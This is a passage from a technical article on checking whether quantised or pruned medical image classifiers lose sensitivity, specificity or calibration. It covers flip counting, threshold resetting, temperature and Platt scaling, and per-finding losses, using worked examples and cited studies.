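Even so, the comparison needs many cancers. If one cancer in ten flips and losses and gains balance exactly, the upper end of the range drops below three points only with about 300 cancers. With the same flip rate, a compressed model that truly does no harm would need about 690 to have an 80% chance of passing. At 80 cancers per 10,000 people, finding 300 means screening nearly 38,000. Clinics can avoid screening that many people by testing on stored images from past cancer patients and a sample of healthy people. They can estimate sensitivity and specificity from such a set, but have to recalculate the positive predictive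 value for the real prevalence. Any patient group that the clinic wants to check separately needs enough cancers of its own.

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026) apply an equivalence margin to medical image classifiers, although they compared two network designs and not an original with its compressed version. They trained ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 4,000 endoscopy images in eight classes and set a margin of three points in either direction. Accuracy was 92.12% for ResNet-50 and 91.70% for the transformer. The range for the difference was −0.33 to +1.18 points, which is within the margin, so they concluded that the two were equivalent. They also used McNemar's test, but explicitly did not take a non-significant result as proof of equivalence.

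Overall accuracy was a reasonable measure for them because each class had 500 images. In a screening programme, the same three-point margin on accuracy would not work, because the compressed model in the example could miss all 68 cancers that the original finds and lose only 0.68 points of accuracy. Screening needs separate margins for sensitivity and specificity, and it helps to express both as numbers of people. In this programme, losing three points of sensitivity means missing 2.4 more cancers per 10,000 people screened, and losing one point of specificity means 99 more false alarms.

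If a clinic compares each new compressed model with the previous one and allows a three-point loss each time, the permitted losses add up. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

### Four networks on mammograms

Kotla and Gomez compared FP32 and INT8 versions of four networks that classify a breast mass or calcification as malignant or benign. The images came from CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of mammograms on which radiologists have outlined the abnormalities. After removing 31 patients who appeared in both the official training and test sets, they had 2,780 images for training and validation and 704 for testing. They trained each network three times with different random seeds, starting from weights trained on everyday photographs. They used 500 training images to set the INT8 ranges and tested actual INT8 models rather than simulations.

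They reported accuracy, AUC and F1, but not sensitivity or specificity. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + errors), where TP is the number of malignant images that the model flags and the errors are missed cancers plus false alarms. Since accuracy determines the number of errors, accuracy and F1 together give a rough estimate of TP as a share of all images, shown in the last column of the table. The estimate treats averages over three runs as if they came from a single run, so only large changes are meaningful.

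| Network | Accuracy, FP32 → INT8 | AUC, FP32 → INT8 | F1, FP32 → INT8 | Malignant and flagged, share of all images (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% → 66.5% | 0.800 → 0.751 | 66.9 → 63.0 | 27% → 29% |
| VGG-16 | 72.4% → 70.3% | 0.784 → 0.768 | 65.7 → 62.2 | 26% → 24% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% → 68.5% | 0.784 → 0.721 | 65.1 → 51.5 | 28% → 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7% → 65.3% | 0.772 → 0.732 | 61.3 → 23.7 | 22% → 5% |

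Ranking these networks by how much accuracy they lost puts them in almost the wrong order for a screening programme. Wide ResNet-50 lost the least, one point, but seems to have flagged about 40% fewer of the malignant images. It also raised fewer false alarms, which offset most of the added misses in its accuracy score. ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy but apparently missed no more cancers than before, so its extra errors were false alarms.

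The most striking case is the transformer, ViT-B/16, whose F1 collapsed while its AUC fell by only 0.04. The INT8 version therefore still ranked malignant images above benign ones nearly as well as the original did. Most likely, its scores for malignant images fell as a group and many ended up below the threshold. This is an inference, since Kotla and Gomez published neither the scores nor results at another threshold, but they do suggest that this network and Wide ResNet-50 would benefit from recalibration. If the inference is right, resetting the threshold might recover much of the lost F1.

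The damage also varied greatly between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points in the INT8 transformer's F1. With the same network design, training images and conversion settings, 94 of 384 predictions changed strongly after conversion in one run and only four did in another. A clinic therefore learns little about its own classifier from the average result for that type of network.

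These losses may not carry over directly to a screening service. Even the FP32 networks were only 70% to 73% accurate, and a network that is unsure about many patients probably puts many scores close to the threshold, where flips happen, so a stronger classifier may lose less. Every image also contained a mass or calcification, whereas most screening mammograms show nothing suspicious.

The size of the test is also unclear. Kotla and Gomez write that the classification results use all 704 test images, but the caption of their results table gives both 704 images and 384 per run, the number with a usable outline of the abnormality. Elsewhere they give 1,152 predictions for the ResNet-50 result, which is three times 384. The 6.5-point loss equals a net 25 images per run if the test had 384 images and 46 if it had 704. The loss is probably real either way, but the smaller differences between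 networks could easily be noise.

### A score that needs no diagnoses

Kotla and Gomez's main aim was to find unreliable INT8 predictions without knowing the diagnosis, which would be valuable to clinics that have plenty of images and few confirmed cases. For each image, they took the two probabilities that the original model gives (malignant and benign), did the same for the INT8 model, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two pairs. If the original gives a probability p of malignancy and the INT8 model gives q, the similarity is

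(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) / (√(p² + (1 − p)²) × √(q² + (1 − q)²))

The similarity equals 1 when the models agree exactly and 0 when each is certain of the opposite answer. The INT8 ResNet-50 was right on 30.1% of predictions with a similarity below 0.8 and on 70.8% of the rest. The other three networks had similar gaps, and the smallest was for Wide ResNet-50 (44.5% against 73.9%).

That looks like a good warning signal until one adds the original model's accuracy on the same images.

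| Network | Predictions with similarity below 0.8 (of 1,152) | Original right | INT8 model right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 123 | 70.1% | 30.7% | 100.8% |
| VGG-16 | 56 | 76.8% | 22.3% | 99.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 211 | 52.4% | 44.6% | 97.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 114 | 74.5% | 25.5% | 100.0% |

(The accuracies are averages over the three runs, so they differ slightly from the pooled figures.)

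The patients with a similarity below 0.8 are mostly flips, meaning the two models gave them different results. Exactly one model is right about each flip, so on a set made up only of flips the two accuracies must add up to 100%, and here they nearly do. The similarity formula leads to the same conclusion, because two scores on the same side of 0.5 can have a similarity below 0.8 only if one model is more than 87.5% sure and the other is less than about 57% sure. A clinic can find flips directly by comparing the two models' lists of referrals.

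Comparing the lists also reveals flips that the similarity does not. A malignancy score that moves from 0.60 to 0.40 crosses the threshold of 0.5, yet the similarity is 0.92. Screening programmes often use low thresholds, where a flip can leave the similarity even higher. With a threshold of 0.10, a patient whose score drops from 0.12 to 0.08 is no longer referred, but the similarity stays above 0.99.

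Kotla and Gomez also compared their similarity score with a simpler warning signal, the INT8 model's own confidence. For each signal, they measured how much less accurate the quarter of predictions with the lowest values was than the rest. For ResNet-50 the gap was 30.3 points with the similarity score and 17.4 with confidence, and the similarity score also gave a larger gap for the other networks. But computing it requires running the original model on every image, so a clinic whose device can't do that could only use the score in advance. If the device can run the original model, the clinic has less reason to compress it.

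Even without diagnoses, counting flips can help detect a problem. If 10% of patients flip, the conversion probably needs another look, whatever their diagnoses. But a low flip rate does not show that the conversion is safe. In the screening example, a 2% rate would mean 200 flipped patients, who in the worst case could include all 68 patients whose cancers the original finds. Diagnoses are also needed to tell which model was right. On the strongest disagreements, the original was right about 70% of the time for ResNet-50 but only about half the time for Wide ResNet-50.

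### Sensitivity before and after compression

*Performance Analysis of Post-Training Quantization for CNN-based Conjunctival Pallor Anemia Detection* (Cruz Romero and Lugo Beauchamp, 2025) is one of the few studies of compressed classifiers that report sensitivity for both the original and compressed models. Its network, a small MobileNet, classifies children as anaemic or not from photographs of the inner eyelid, because a pale lining is a sign of low haemoglobin. The researchers used 710 images of children aged 6 to 59 months from ten health facilities in Ghana, with blood tests as the reference, and converted the network with NVIDIA's tools.

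| Format | Accuracy | Sensitivity | AUC | File size | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 93.1% | 95.0% | 0.966 | 9.13 MB | 48.6 ms |
| 16-bit floating point | 92.5% | 94.0% | 0.965 | 4.61 MB | 37.4 ms |
| INT8 | 71.3% | 75.2% | 0.901 | 9.24 MB | 91.9 ms |
| INT4 | 43.1% | 1.0% | 0.639 | 17.75 MB | 49.5 ms |

At INT8 the network missed one anaemic child in four, compared with one in twenty before compression. Cruz Romero and Lugo Beauchamp do not give specificity. If the test images had the same share of anaemic children as the whole collection (60%), specificity fell from about 90% to about 65%, so the INT8 version was worse at recognising both anaemic and non-anaemic children. The INT4 version found almost no anaemic children.

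This is poor evidence that 8 bits are too few for the task. Converting a model to INT8 should make it smaller and faster, but this one was slightly larger than the original and took nearly twice as long to run, so something probably went wrong in the export. The settings may also have contributed, because the software set the ranges of the internal signals from the largest value it saw, which lets extreme values distort them. The study does show that a standard tool, run with its default settings, can turn a sensitive classifier into one that no programme should use.

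Krishnan and Sundaresan found a similar spread in networks that detect fractures in X-rays. They removed duplicates from 10,581 images, leaving 3,883, and kept 15% of those (about 580) for testing. At INT8, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 79.6% and MobileNetV2's from 94.9% to 89.9%, while LeNet, a simple design from the 1990s, stayed at 92.8%. With dynamic quantisation, which also uses 8-bit weights, EfficientNet-B0 stayed at 96.4%. This suggests that the fixed signal ranges caused the loss of accuracy, rather than the rounded weights.

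The paper reports sensitivity and specificity only for the original networks. EfficientNet-B0 started at 95.0% and 97.4%, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which of the two collapsed. The paper then ranks all 32 versions by a formula that combines accuracy with file size and speed. The INT8 EfficientNet-B0 came ninth, ahead of every version of ResNet-152, including the original, which was 98.6% accurate. Such a score lets a small file make up for missed fractures, so it is not a sound basis for choosing a medical classifier.

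Other studies report almost no loss. In *Rapid Convolutional Neural Networks for Gram-Stained Image Classification*, Kim, Maros and colleagues (2022) sorted microscope images of bacteria into two classes. Their integer versions scored between 1.1 points worse and 0.9 points better than the versions before conversion. Pruning did not hurt two of their three networks, and ResNet-50 even gained a little accuracy with 90% of its weights removed. MobileNet fell to 61.7% accuracy at the same sparsity, and another 36 days of training brought it only to 83%. On chest X-rays, *TeleZK-FL*, a system for monitoring patients remotely, had an AUC of 0.878 at FP32, 0.877 at INT8 and 0.821 at INT4.

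These results for INT8 are encouraging, and there is no reason to doubt them, but one study reports only accuracy and the other only AUC. A shift like the one that probably affected the transformer on mammograms can leave AUC unchanged, and if the disease is rare, sensitivity can fall considerably while accuracy stays within one point.

Some reports of unchanged performance have even less evidence behind them. *Model Compression Engine for Wearable Devices Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Delgado-López, Seda-Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) states in its abstract that the compressed models maintained an F1 of 87.18%. But the results section gives that figure for the network before compression, and reports only size, speed and power use for the compressed versions. The uncompressed network's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 77% of the test images were positive,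 while cancers make up 25% of the collection. The "positive" class may therefore be the lesions that are not skin cancer, in which case the recall of 81.91% is the specificity for skin cancer.

Selvan and colleagues used screening mammograms from people up to the age of 55, but they reduced the precision of the numbers used during training, and none of their finished classifiers ran in INT8. They trained with 16-bit calculations or weights and an 8-bit optimiser, the part of the training software that decides how to adjust the weights. DenseNet's accuracy at deciding whether a breast needed follow-up was 73.8% with standard training and 74.5% with 16-bit weights and the 8-bit optimiser. With the same changes, the vision transformer's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 69.0%, and its training failed to converge at least once.

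Accuracy is hard to interpret here too. Two thirds of the images belonged to one class, so labelling every image with that class would have given an accuracy of about 67%. The transformer's lowest accuracy was 66.5%, when it used 16-bit calculations and the 8-bit optimiser together. That figure alone doesn't show whether the network could still distinguish between patients.

Published figures for sensitivity and specificity before and after compression are hard to find for diabetic retinopathy and tuberculosis, where screening software is already in use. Manufacturers could easily publish the eight counts in a table like the one for the 10,000 people above, since the counts don't identify any patient. A buyer could use them to calculate both measures for each model, the number of flips in each direction and whether the loss stays within a chosen margin.

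## Checking probabilities and resetting the threshold

Compression can change a patient's screening result for two reasons. It may shift everyone's score in the same way, which a clinic can correct with a formula or a new threshold. Or it may add an error that differs from patient to patient, which no formula applied to the scores can remove. The clinic first needs to check how well the scores match the actual rates of disease.

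### Comparing scores with outcomes

Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability of disease. Probability calibration is the match between these scores and reality: among patients with a score of 0.10, about one in ten should have the disease. (A badly calibrated score can still rank patients well.)

To check calibration, an analyst sorts patients into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its patients who have the disease. A reliability diagram plots this share against the average score. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high, as Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2022) explain in *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*. Points above it mean that the scores are too low.

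Here is an invented check on 1,000 patients.

| Score | Patients | Average score | Patients with the disease | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 900 | 1% | 9 | 1% | 0 points |
| 5% to 30% | 80 | 10% | 4 | 5% | 5 points |
| Above 30% | 20 | 60% | 8 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

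0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.008

The scores are therefore off by only 0.8 points on average, but the scores of the 20 highest-scoring patients are 20 points too high. These patients barely affect the ECE because 90% of patients are in the lowest bin. Huber, Göhner and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Neural Network Inference on Embedded Systems*, found a similar imbalance in a small network that detects one spoken word. Most of its ECE came from scores below 0.1 because most recordings did not contain the word. In screening, the gap in narrow bins around the threshold is more useful than the ECE.

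The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, counting disease as 1 and health as 0. If every patient in the table had their bin's average score, the Brier score would be 0.0185. Replacing each patient's score with the observed share of patients with disease in their bin would lower it only to 0.0175. The remaining error arises because the scores don't fully separate sick from healthy people.

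A model that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 2.1%, the prevalence in this sample, would have an ECE of zero, even though it could not distinguish patients with the disease from those without it. Its Brier score would be 0.0206, worse than the classifier's. A lower ECE after compression is therefore an improvement only if the model still ranks patients as well as before.

### When every logit shrinks by 20%

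The final sum z that a network turns into a score p is also called the logit, and it equals ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose compression multiplies every logit by 0.8. Clipping could have roughly this effect because it cuts off the strongest signals.

A patient with a logit of −3.0 has a score of 4.7%. After compression the logit is −2.4 and the score is 8.3%, so the programme now refers this patient at a threshold of 5%. The same happens to everyone whose original score was between 2.5% and 5%. The ranking of patients does not change, so the AUC stays the same.

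The effect on a whole programme can be large. Take 10,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease, and a perfectly calibrated original model with an AUC of 0.96. (The logits in this example follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2.5, centred on −7.0 for healthy people and −0.8 for the others.)

| | Cases found, of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 5% threshold | 162 | 506 |
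| Every logit 20% smaller, same threshold | 176 | 892 |
| Every logit 20% larger, same threshold | 150 | not above the original's 506 |

With shrinkage, the programme finds 14 more cases but also raises 386 more false alarms, which could overwhelm a small clinic. Stretching is more dangerous because the programme misses 12 more cases, and few people would report the drop in referrals as a problem.

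With a threshold of 50%, neither change would alter any result, because the logit there is zero and 0.8 × 0 is zero. *Reliability-Preserving Compression for Deployable Medical Image Segmentation* (Kumar, Baruah and colleagues, 2026) proves the general point. If two classes have logits of a and 0, and rounding turns them into a − δ and δ, the first class stays the most probable as long as δ is less than a/2. But the gap between them shrinks from a to a − 2δ, so the model becomes less certain. Counting only changes in the most probable class cannot reveal this shift, which matters most in screening, where thresholds are often low.

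### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T. An analyst runs the compressed model on patients with known diagnoses and picks the T that gives the lowest average loss. If p is the predicted probability of disease, the loss is −ln(p) for a patient with the disease and −ln(1 − p) for one without it. In the shrinkage example the best T is 0.8, which returns every patient's score to its original value, since −2.4/0.8 = −3.0.

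Temperature scaling always leaves a score of 50% where it is, so it can't correct a shift that lowers every logit by, say, 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it has a second number:

corrected score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(α + βz)</sup>)

Here β scales the logits and α shifts them. Setting α = 0 and β = 1/T gives temperature scaling. Compression can cause a shift. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the ECE of one small language model rose by 0.154 at 4 bits on a set of yes-or-no questions. The model's share of "yes" answers had fallen from 58% to 19%, when the correct share was 62%. Correcting only the shift brought the ECE to 0.031 below its value before compression. This improved the probabilities but did not make the model useful, because it could not separate right answers from wrong ones either way.

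The images for fitting these numbers must come from patients the network has not seen in training. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) tested uncompressed networks with and without this separation. ResNet-50's ECE was 0.003 when images from the same patients could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.032 when the patients were separate. Like the range-setting images, the fitting images should also come from the clinic's own scanners and from patients who are not in the final comparison.

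Disease is often far more common in stored images than in a screening population. If half the patients used for fitting have the disease but only 2% of screened people do, the corrected scores will be much too high. Adding ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.5/0.5), or −3.89, to every corrected logit fixes this, turning a score of 50% into 2%. This assumes that the sick and healthy people in the sample resemble the sick and healthy people in the screening programme, respectively.

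Rescaling is not always necessary. Rajaraman and colleagues studied uncompressed classifiers that learned from few diseased images. They trained DenseNet-121 on photographs of 1,000 healthy retinas and 200 with diabetic retinopathy, then tested it on 300 of each. Its scores were too low, and Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.212 to 0.033. At a threshold of 0.5, scaling raised accuracy from 74.2% to 81.2%. But when they chose the threshold from the data, accuracy was 81.3% with or without scaling, because scaling had not changed the order of the scores. The best threshold was 0.21 for the raw scores and 0.47 for the scaled ones.

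In a second test in the same study, a network trained on 226 normal chest X-rays and 45 showing tuberculosis missed all 100 tuberculosis cases at a threshold of 0.5. Moving the threshold to 0.16 raised accuracy from 50.0% to 63.5%, which is still poor, but the raw scores clearly contained some information.

A clinic that uses the score only to decide on referral can therefore choose a new threshold without rescaling the compressed model's scores. Rescaling is worth doing when doctors read the score as a risk, when software combines it with the patient's age or history, or when a guideline states the threshold as a probability.

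### How many diseased cases a new threshold needs

To reach a sensitivity of 90%, the analyst sets the threshold so that 90% of people with the disease score above it on the compressed model. The analyst then uses healthy people's scores, which don't affect the choice of threshold, to estimate how many false alarms it will cause.

The threshold depends on which cases happen to be in the sample. If a threshold flags 72 of 80 diseased cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 97%. Narrowing this range to within three percentage points of the estimate takes about 385 diseased cases.

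A programme may instead want to be 95% confident that the true sensitivity is at least 90%. It then has to allow fewer misses in the sample. The rule is that a model with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% should have at most a 5% chance of missing so few. With no misses at all, this takes 29 cases, because 0.9<sup>29</sup> is 4.7%, and fewer cases cannot give that assurance however well the model does. Using the programme of 10,000 people from above, the original model's ranking gives these results:

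| Diseased cases available | Misses allowed | Sensitivity in the sample | False alarms if the true sensitivity is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | 96% | about 2,300 |
| 300 | 21 | 93% | about 1,500 |
| No limit | 10% of cases | 90% | about 1,100 |

If the sample is small, the programme has to set a lower threshold to be safe, so more healthy people get extra tests. The cases in the sample also need to resemble those that screening finds. Cancers from patients who already had symptoms are probably easier to see, so a threshold based on them would be too high.

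As a less expensive check, the clinic can run both models on several thousand of its own unlabelled images and choose the threshold at which the compressed model refers the same share of people as the original. If compression only shrank or shifted the logits, the compressed model will then refer exactly the same people. It will also repeat the original's mistakes, and the clinic still needs a final test on patients with known diagnoses.

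### What rescaling cannot repair

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope β, and moving the threshold all keep patients in the same order, so none of them can raise the AUC. After compression, Kotla and Gomez's Wide ResNet-50 had worse ranking and a lower F1 on mammograms. A new threshold could recover some of the F1 but not the ranking.

In screening, even a small loss of ranking accuracy can cause many more false alarms or missed cases. In the invented programme, a threshold with 90% sensitivity causes about 1,100 false alarms when the AUC is 0.96. If compression lowered the AUC to 0.94, the same sensitivity would cause about 1,750. No threshold would restore both the old sensitivity and the old number of false alarms, so the clinic would have to accept more false alarms or more missed cases.

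*Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026), a study of language models, makes the same point about pruning, that one temperature can't restore a separation between classes that the pruned network no longer represents. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, note that temperature scaling never changes a model's top answer, so it can't undo flips in that answer. Rescaling helps a screening programme slightly more. Because the programme's threshold isn't tied to 50%, rescaling can undo flips caused by the same shrinkage or shift in every image's score.

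Plotting the compressed model's logits against the original model's for the same patients helps to show how much of the error rescaling can correct. If the points lie close to a straight line, rescaling will correct most of it, and the scatter around the line is the error that remains. Logits may also shrink by different amounts in different patient groups, in which case a single temperature will suit some groups better than others.

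One study of a pruned medical classifier shows why recalibration results need careful checking. In *Using deep learning for predicting cleansing quality of colon capsule endoscopy images*, Sharma, Hindberg and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 to grade bowel cleanliness, from poor to excellent, in images from a swallowed camera. They used 500 images, each graded by 14 clinicians, and pruned whole channels step by step. At 79% sparsity, average cross-validation accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 79.2% before pruning.

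The pruned network did much worse on 396 images from another study. Sharma and colleagues used 99 of these images to fit a method that calculates a separate temperature for each image, and tested it on the other 297. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to between 71.0% and 77.1%, depending on the settings. Dividing all of an image's logits by the same positive number cannot change which class scores highest, so the gain must have come from something other than temperature scaling as usually defined. The procedure also made the network worse at recognising poor images, which may indicate an incomplete examination. Overall accuracy rose partly because the new images included many excellent ones. Sharma and colleagues did not report ECE, so it is unclear whether the probabilities improved.

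### Studies of calibration after compression

Few studies have measured the calibration of a quantised or pruned medical image classifier. The abstract of *Quantization of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, the review of 72 studies, does not mention calibration. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, and the findings are mixed.

The closest medical evidence is from Kumar and colleagues, whose networks outline organs and diseased areas in scans and give a probability for each pixel. The researchers reported calibration alongside Dice, which measures overlap with the expert's outline.

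| Scans | ECE at 32 bits | ECE at 8 bits | ECE at 4 bits | Dice, 32 bits → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate (MRI) | 0.1025 | 0.1032 | 0.1144 | 0.886 → 0.881 |
| Lungs with COVID-19 (CT) | 0.2064 | 0.2059 | 0.3653 | 0.785 → 0.651 |
| Abdominal organs | 0.0527 | 0.0525 | 0.0703 | 0.778 → 0.745 |
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 0.0866 | 0.0854 | 0.1196 | 0.733 → 0.646 |

Calibration hardly changed at 8 bits but got worse every time at 4 bits. On the prostate scans, Dice fell by only 0.005 at 4 bits, but the pattern of certain and uncertain pixels changed a great deal (its rank correlation with the original model's pattern was 0.32). A doctor using the model's uncertainty to decide which outlines to check would have looked in different places.

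One result in the study shows that ECE can be misleading on its own. On the lung scans, a method with 2-bit weights had a lower ECE than the original model (0.157 against 0.206) and a lower Brier score, but its Dice score fell from 0.785 to 0.677. In all the lung and prostate results, the Brier score is about twice the ECE, as expected from a model that is nearly certain about every pixel. Both measures then mainly reflect the number of wrong pixels, so they can improve when a model gets more background pixels right, even if it outlines the disease less well.

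Kumar and colleagues also used calibration to choose the precision of each layer. They lowered the precision of one layer at a time, tested the whole network on separate scans with known outlines, and kept the change only if Dice, ECE and two measures of uncertainty stayed within set limits. The prostate network became 7.3 times smaller, with an ECE of 0.1026, almost the same as the original's.

In their study of embedded systems, Huber and colleagues converted networks to TensorFlow Lite, a format for phones and small devices, but did not test rounding. They mention no change to INT8 in the calibration test. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on everyday photographs went from 0.0431 to 0.0420, and that of the word-detecting network from 0.0041 to 0.0042. Individual scores moved between bins even though the ECE barely changed. Converting the file format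 alone therefore seems fairly harmless to calibration on average.

The largest body of evidence comes from everyday photographs. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 simulated quantisation methods on ten vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved in nearly 40% of the 20,160 evaluations at 8 bits, and both ECE and accuracy improved in 8.5%.

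The effect on calibration depended on the original model's training data and the quantisation method. Models trained on carefully selected images often became better calibrated, while ECE rose by 49% in models trained on LAION, a huge and noisy collection of web images. Rounding finished models without further training raised ECE by 98% when the part that reads the descriptions was also rounded, whereas quantisation-aware training lowered ECE by 5% overall. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding noise dampens overconfidence, but they also found that some of the models trained on selected images were underconfident to begin with, which doesn't fit this explanation. The cause remains unclear.

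These models multiply their similarity scores by a fixed number that acts as an inverse temperature. Retuning this number on a small set of images and captions lowered the quantised models' average ECE to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. Because the originals were not retuned in the same way, this is strong evidence for temperature scaling but only weak evidence that quantisation itself helps. Retuning worked better with a selected collection of images than with a noisy one.

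Results for pruning are mixed too. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024), removing individual weights lowered ECE at every sparsity up to 70%. *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (2023) trained networks on partly wrong labels and found that full networks were overconfident and pruned networks underconfident. The pruned networks had higher ECE in two comparisons (0.114 against 0.052, and 0.122 against 0.101). *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression* (2023) found that, unlike pruning, reducing precision from 32 bits to as few as 2 kept ECE the same or lowered it.

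Results for language models are also mixed. Yang and colleagues found that 4-bit versions had a higher ECE than the original in 58% to 67% of 72 combinations of model and test, depending on the method. In *Measurement Artifacts*, only 11 of 80 changes in ECE were clearly different from zero. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of INT8 biomedical text classifiers in all four cases reported, for example from 0.188 to 0.105, though on only 200 examples.

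The original model's calibration may explain why these findings differ. Suppose its logits were 25% too far from zero, so that a patient with a true risk of 4.7% had a logit of −3.75 and a score of 2.3%. Shrinking every logit by 20% would correct this score. The same shrinkage would worsen the calibration of a model that started out well calibrated or underconfident. Overconfidence also makes damage harder to detect by testing accuracy. *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (Xia, Ha and colleagues, 2021) found that rounding mostly changes low-confidence predictions, so an overconfident network loses less accuracy.

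A clinic may need a new threshold after compression even if every probability has become more accurate. If the clinic had set its threshold at 3% using the overconfident original, it would not have referred the patient in this example. The compressed model gives the correct risk of 4.7%, so the clinic would now refer this patient and everyone else whose score rose past 3%, and it would need to reset the threshold.

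## Checking rare diseases and difficult images

Many classifiers check each image for several diseases. A chest X-ray classifier may give 20 scores per image, one for each finding (any abnormality a radiologist would report, such as a hernia or fluid around the lung). Each finding needs its own threshold. Compression can barely affect detection of 19 findings but make detection of the other one unreliable.

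### What an average hides

Suppose a clinic tests both models on stored X-rays showing three findings. The numbers are invented.

| Finding | Patients who have it | Original finds | Compressed model loses | Compressed model gains | Sensitivity, original → compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 1,200 | 1,020 | 30 | 28 | 85.0% → 84.8% |
| Nodule | 400 | 280 | 16 | 12 | 70.0% → 69.0% |
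| Hernia | 20 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 75.0% → 55.0% |
| All three | 1,620 | 1,315 | 51 | 41 | 81.2% → 80.6% |

Sensitivity over all patients falls by 0.6 points, while sensitivity for hernia falls by 20. The equal-weight average of the three sensitivities makes the loss easier to see, falling from 76.7% to 69.6%. But with 20 findings, a 20-point fall in one would lower this average by only one point.

Choosing 20 thresholds is difficult, so researchers often use average precision (AP), which doesn't require any. The analyst sorts patients by their score for one disease, from highest to lowest, and for each patient who has the disease, calculates the share of patients up to and including that patient who have it. AP is the average of these shares. If three patients have the disease and rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and AP is 0.6. Random scores give an AP close to the disease's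 prevalence.

When a disease is rare, a model's losses can lower the AP sharply while barely changing the AUC. Suppose 10 of 10,000 X-rays show a hernia, and the model ranks those 10 directly behind 100 X-rays without one. The AUC is 0.99 and the AP is 0.051. If compression pushes them behind 200, the AUC is still 0.98, but the AP falls by almost half, to 0.027.

Average precision (AP) depends on prevalence, so the original and compressed models have to run on the same images. Like the AUC, AP doesn't change when every patient's score shifts by the same amount, so a clinic also needs the sensitivity for each disease.

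### Thirty models of each kind

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, developed the method that later studies of medical images adapted. Even without compression, two networks that start training from different random numbers disagree on some images, so comparing one original model with one compressed model can't show which classes compression usually harms. The researchers therefore trained 30 models for each setting. On ImageNet, they pruned ResNet-50 gradually during training and also quantised finished networks in three ways.

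They subtracted each model's overall accuracy from its accuracy in each of the 1,000 classes, then compared the 30 original models with the 30 compressed ones using a t-test for each class. A class counted as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Disagreement images, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
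| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| INT8, dynamic | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| INT8, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The test used a significance limit of 0.05, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would count as affected even if compression had no effect. The results for 16-bit numbers and 30% pruning were close to that. INT8 affected clearly more classes (119), but pruning 70% of the weights affected about three times as many (372). The two methods reduce the network's size by similar amounts, since INT8 keeps a quarter of the bits and the pruning keeps 30% of the weights. Among the affected classes, the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

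The last column counts disagreement images, which the paper calls pruning identified exemplars, or PIEs. An image is a disagreement image if the most common answer among the 30 original models differs from the most common answer among the 30 compressed models. Identifying these images doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Many of these disagreements probably have little to do with compression. Rounding to 16 bits should change almost no answers, yet it produced 2,019 disagreement images, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. This is most likely because the paper compared separately trained sets of networks, which would disagree on some images even without compression. If so, only the excess over roughly 2,000 measures the effect of compression, and INT8 produced hardly more than that.

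Disagreement images are hard for the original model too. An unpruned network correctly classified 39.8% of the disagreement images identified at 90% pruning, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues showed 85 volunteers 1,230 images without telling them which were disagreement images. The volunteers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of disagreement images and 9% of the others. They saw several objects in 59% of disagreement images and 40% of the others, and a choice between very similar classes in 44% of disagreement images and 9% of the others. Visible defects such as blur were about equally common in both groups.

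However, heavy pruning made networks more sensitive to image defects. On photographs with added speckles, known as impulse noise, accuracy was 42.2% for the original networks and 25.3% at 90% pruning. The gap was much smaller when the brightness was changed (69.5% against 64.1%). A clinic with an old, noisy scanner should therefore test the compressed model on images from that scanner.

### Rare findings on chest X-rays

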